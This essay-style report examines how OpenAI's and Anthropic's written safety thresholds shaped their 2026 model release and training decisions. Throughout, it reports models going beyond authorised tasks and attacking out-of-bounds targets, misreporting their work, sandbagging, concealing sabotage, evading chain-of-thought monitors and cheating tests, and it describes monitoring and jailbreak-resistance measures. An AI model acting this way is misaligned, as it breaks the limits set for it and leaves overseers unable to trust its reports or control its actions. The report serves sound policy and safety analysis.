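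The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's broader assessment estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's Ajeya Cotra took the findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. When the evidence is this imprecise, a rule that depends on a factor of 2 leaves the decision to whoever interprets the data.

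On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy permits this because the company counts expected doublings as well as observed ones. Counting expected doublings makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. A threshold that required proof would be met too late, just as famine was declared too late in Somalia.

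Outsiders can't easily check an expectation, though. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing did not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and that the company had stopped METR from publishing forecasts for future models. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to speed up.

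### The case for fixing thresholds in advance

A company that sets its threshold before it has a model to sell has less reason to choose a convenient one. Koessler and colleagues argue that a stated limit on risk guards against motivated reasoning about what is acceptable and makes companies more likely to act on their own estimates. It can also direct safety work to where it reduces risk most. Publishing the threshold lets employees, journalists and evaluators hold the company to it. METR could dispute Anthropic's reading of its data only because Anthropic had written down what would count as crossing its threshold.

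Written goals can also be specific enough to check. Anthropic's bug bounty rewards outside participants for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The company set itself a deadline of 1 January 2027 to build an internal method that was at least as good as those participants at finding such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Anthropic assessed the result itself, using a test and a deadline it had set beforehand.

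Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Capability tests create the same problem, since a developer that tests less thoroughly will find fewer dangerous abilities. It is also difficult to say what level of capability is too high, because the same ability can help both a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker.

Companies can also change their thresholds easily. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some of the changes improved it, such as giving the trust the power to approve outside reviewers, and AI changes so fast that a policy nobody could amend would soon be out of date. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed a threshold to correct it or to avoid being bound by it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of published frameworks, found that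 twelve companies describe how they will update their policies, while only eight state conditions for halting their development plans.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears the risk. By November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was also asking for laws. Those proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies, and would impose speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers would find a legal limit much harder to change than their own thresholds. But to enforce a speed limit, a regulator would have to measure the same acceleration that METR, even with unusual access to one company's data, could only estimate as a factor between 1.3 and 3.

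## AI release decisions in 2026 compared with the written thresholds

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic applied their written thresholds to three new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, and a few weeks later held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, although it rated the risk of misalignment (the model acting against its developer's intentions) slightly higher than for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most public information about the evidence and reasons for each decision comes from the company that made it.

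### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt development

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In April 2025, OpenAI's rule for a model at this level was to "halt further development" until the company had specified which safeguards and security standards would be good enough.

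The table lists the events in order, as described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its *Path to Astra* (2026) and the company's other posts. It begins in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use, in an attack that did not involve Astra.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Stated reason |
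|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some research runs that used tools, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks | The attack |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra's test results |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | The attack and Astra's results |
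| 28 August | Restarted that run | New requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and said its safeguards were sufficient for release | Further tests |
| 3 September | Began the release, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | The safeguards |

On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, while many other tasks remained paused. Pausing only part of the work was arguably consistent with the framework, which required extra safeguards if a model was forecast to become Critical but required a halt only if it had become Critical. A stricter reader could argue that a company that can't rule out the Critical level should act as if the model has reached it.

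When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the rule required a halt unless the company had specified adequate standards. OpenAI partly met that condition on 18 August, before restarting the large training run, by publishing security requirements such as isolating risky work from the internet. The closest thing to a standard for release is a passage in *Path to Astra* that requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing the model and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI published that passage on the same day it said Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so outsiders could not use it to predict the decision.

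The 2025 framework also included a plan to update the text before any model became Critical. A critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to that level. On 18 August 2026, the company had a rule for stopping but was still promising to revise the framework and had not finished writing the rule for starting again. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 update.

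### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the release, reports the test results. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a goal, but no hints. Within 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to break the public version. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

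Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the first definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, OpenAI could have argued that Astra did not meet it.

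OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which counts in its favour. But it had less to lose from this reading because it announced at the same time that the model was safe enough to release. A company has a stronger reason to read a threshold narrowly when crossing it would keep a finished model off the market for months.

### What the Critical level added

The July attack is enough to explain the two-week training pause, so the effect of the threshold is easier to see in OpenAI's monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

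The monitoring system also has a decision rule. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default resembles Allegheny County's high-risk protocol and is much more specific than the requirement that safeguards be sufficient for release.

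On 22 September OpenAI released two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated them as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as their predecessors. This is consistent with the level determining the safeguards, but Astra was also much better at hacking than the smaller models, so OpenAI might have protected it more heavily even without a named level. No nearly identical models fall on either side of the line between High and Critical, so they can't be compared the way defendants with 13 and 14 points could be in Kentucky.

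### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the company should choose a measure for each safeguard and a level the safeguard must reach. In the system card, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card does not give a minimum acceptable rate.

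An attacker who fails can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. The real figure could be very different, because attempts are not independent and the 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also uses separate systems to block harmful answers. Four outside companies that tested Astra's safeguards found no way around them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. Whether 91.5% is enough therefore depends on how well the other safeguards work and how many attempts an attacker can make before OpenAI closes the account.

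OpenAI also had an option between a full release and none. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. For advanced security work, OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers access first, then expand it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit with the standard safeguards, compared with 92% through Daybreak Blue. The extra option changes the decision, as it did for the patient who could have venography before treatment, because a risk too high for a full release may be acceptable for a restricted one.

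Testers found a weakness in one of the safeguards, OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting). Astra had more control over that text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes concealed sabotage.

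Under the 2025 framework, if a model at the High or Critical level could undermine its safeguards, a "potential response" was to require a safety argument that held up despite that ability. OpenAI answered that the worrying results came mainly from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. This is a reasonable argument about Astra's tendencies, but the framework also covered what a model is able to do.

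Outside evidence on Astra's tendencies was less reassuring than OpenAI's own test. OpenAI gave the models very difficult hacking problems and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs Astra continued after being told that the targets were out of bounds.

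The Institute tested Astra before its public release, but without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It acknowledged that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have changed its behavior. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI replayed about 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.83% of them, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

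The written threshold is probably why OpenAI had to strengthen its protections before releasing Astra, but the company used its own judgement to decide when they were strong enough.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the missing pass mark

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

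Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work, but she did not give a score it had to reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is no more specific. It explains that the company holds back models such as this one when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". So there seems to have been no public pass mark. There may have been an internal one, since OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it widely.

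The 2025 framework gives only a rough guide. It suggests that a company could cite "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception as part of its case that a model is safe. Nobody outside OpenAI could use that phrase to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra should pass.

OpenAI may have used a simpler rule, that a new model should not be less safe than the one it replaces. The two worse evaluation results fit that explanation. But GPT-6 Astra had also done worse than its predecessor in the British simulations, and OpenAI released it. If OpenAI had such a rule, it probably applied the rule only to its own tests.

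The decision also involved a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. But an agent that persists through obstacles may also use an outside service without permission. An agent that asks before every step is safer but less useful. Setting a pass mark for staying within authority would mean deciding how much usefulness to give up for safety, which may be why the company had trouble stating one.

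OpenAI already collects data that would suit a numerical threshold for release. When it replayed 50,319 coding tasks, its system flagged serious misbehaviour in 42 (0.083%) with GPT-6 Sol and 66 (0.131%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a hypothetical rule that OpenAI releases a model only if this rate is below 0.1%, GPT-6 Sol would pass and GPT-5.6 Sol would fail. But because of chance variation, GPT-6 Sol's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.11%. OpenAI would need more than twice as many tasks to show that a rate of 0.083% was reliably below the limit. It would also have to decide in advance whether to release a model whose plausible range includes the limit.

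OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. In one biology test, a model predicts how changes to a protein affect its function. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts and chose a score of 0.60 as a preliminary sign of Critical ability. Astra scored 0.40. The thresholds don't bind the company, which makes its final decision on all the evidence, but readers can use them to see how close a model came.

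The case of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a release without an explicit threshold. OpenAI gave up the model's planned launch the day before the company's annual developer conference, apparently on the judgement of its safety staff. But without a published standard, nobody can tell whether OpenAI would also hold back the next model with similar results.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and a higher risk rating

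Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It treated the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's policy calls for safeguards at CB-1, not a delay, and would not have barred the release even at CB-2. The thresholds therefore affected how Anthropic released the model, but they could hardly have prevented the release.

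The company rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for Claude Opus 5. This change does not appear to have required any specific action, because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its threshold for automated AI research.

A higher risk need not change a decision unless it crosses a threshold, so the increase alone does not mean Anthropic should have held the model back. But Anthropic's policy does not require a halt at any particular rating of misalignment risk, so a reader can't tell how much closer the company came to stopping. The risk bands in the REVEAL-HF alert also came without a prescribed action.

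The change from "very low" to "low" also doesn't show whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold. A rating can rise even if a model behaves no worse than the last one, because evaluators have become less certain or because people have started giving the model more important work. Anthropic may have responded to the higher rating by monitoring the model more closely, but if so, that decision was based on judgement.

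Anthropic's later decision to slow down is no easier to trace to a rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based partly on TechCrunch's coverage, says that Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incidents. The delay could have been connected with the automated-research threshold, which the company told regulators in November it had met, or with its chief executive's campaign for a slower pace.

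### Publicity, law and commercial pressure

These are self-reported cases without a comparison group. Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with Astra if it had never written a framework. Companies release only a few leading models a year, and each differs from the last, so outsiders can't compare many similar decisions as researchers did with bail. Public attention also goes to models that a company delays or calls dangerous, so few people would have reason to question a developer's decision that a model fell just short of a threshold.

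Publicity is one rival explanation for the pauses, because any further accident after the Hugging Face attack would have been especially embarrassing. If publicity were the main cause, OpenAI should have paused after incidents and not after private test results, but it paused after both. The two-week training pause followed the attack, and in September the company halted training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. The pause of 7 August and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed OpenAI's own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the August slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Still, the August pause and the shelving of Astra both came within three months of the attack, when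 the company may have been unusually cautious about any bad result.

Legal duties are another possible explanation. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May in response to new laws, covers attacks on computers and loss of control over AI, the two main concerns in the Astra decision. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to follow a careful procedure, whatever it thought of its voluntary framework.

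Commercial pressure could have favoured either releasing GPT-6.1 Astra or delaying it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market flotations in August. A delay gives rivals time to catch up, but a serious accident shortly before a flotation could cost far more. OpenAI might also have held the model back solely because its business customers would have had little use for an agent that gave false accounts of its work.

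The same article reports that OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to continue. Differences in the companies' models, recent incidents and evidence make it hard to tell how much their rules affected these decisions. A written threshold may have made it easier for OpenAI's leaders to defend a delay to investors, much as a recommendation may have let Kentucky's judges share the blame for a release.

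Before testing its next model, a developer could tell an outside evaluator which scores would lead it to delay release. This would make it easier to tell whether the rule affected the decision. If the model reached those scores and the developer delayed it, the rule would be a more likely cause. If the developer released the model anyway, it would have to explain why it overrode the rule. Publicity and law would still affect the decision, but the developer could no longer choose the threshold after seeing the results.

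### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

By December, OpenAI was arguing for thresholds that would apply to all developers. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass one of these limits, and society could adjust the limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a disadvantage, which shared rules would reduce, and that it had not known whether rivals were applying comparable standards.

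OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easier to calculate than the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, but it is only loosely connected with harm, as is the amount of computing power used in training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

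For the first limit, OpenAI wants the safety criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model. Such a rule would have made Astra's ability to evade monitors central to the release decision. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check.
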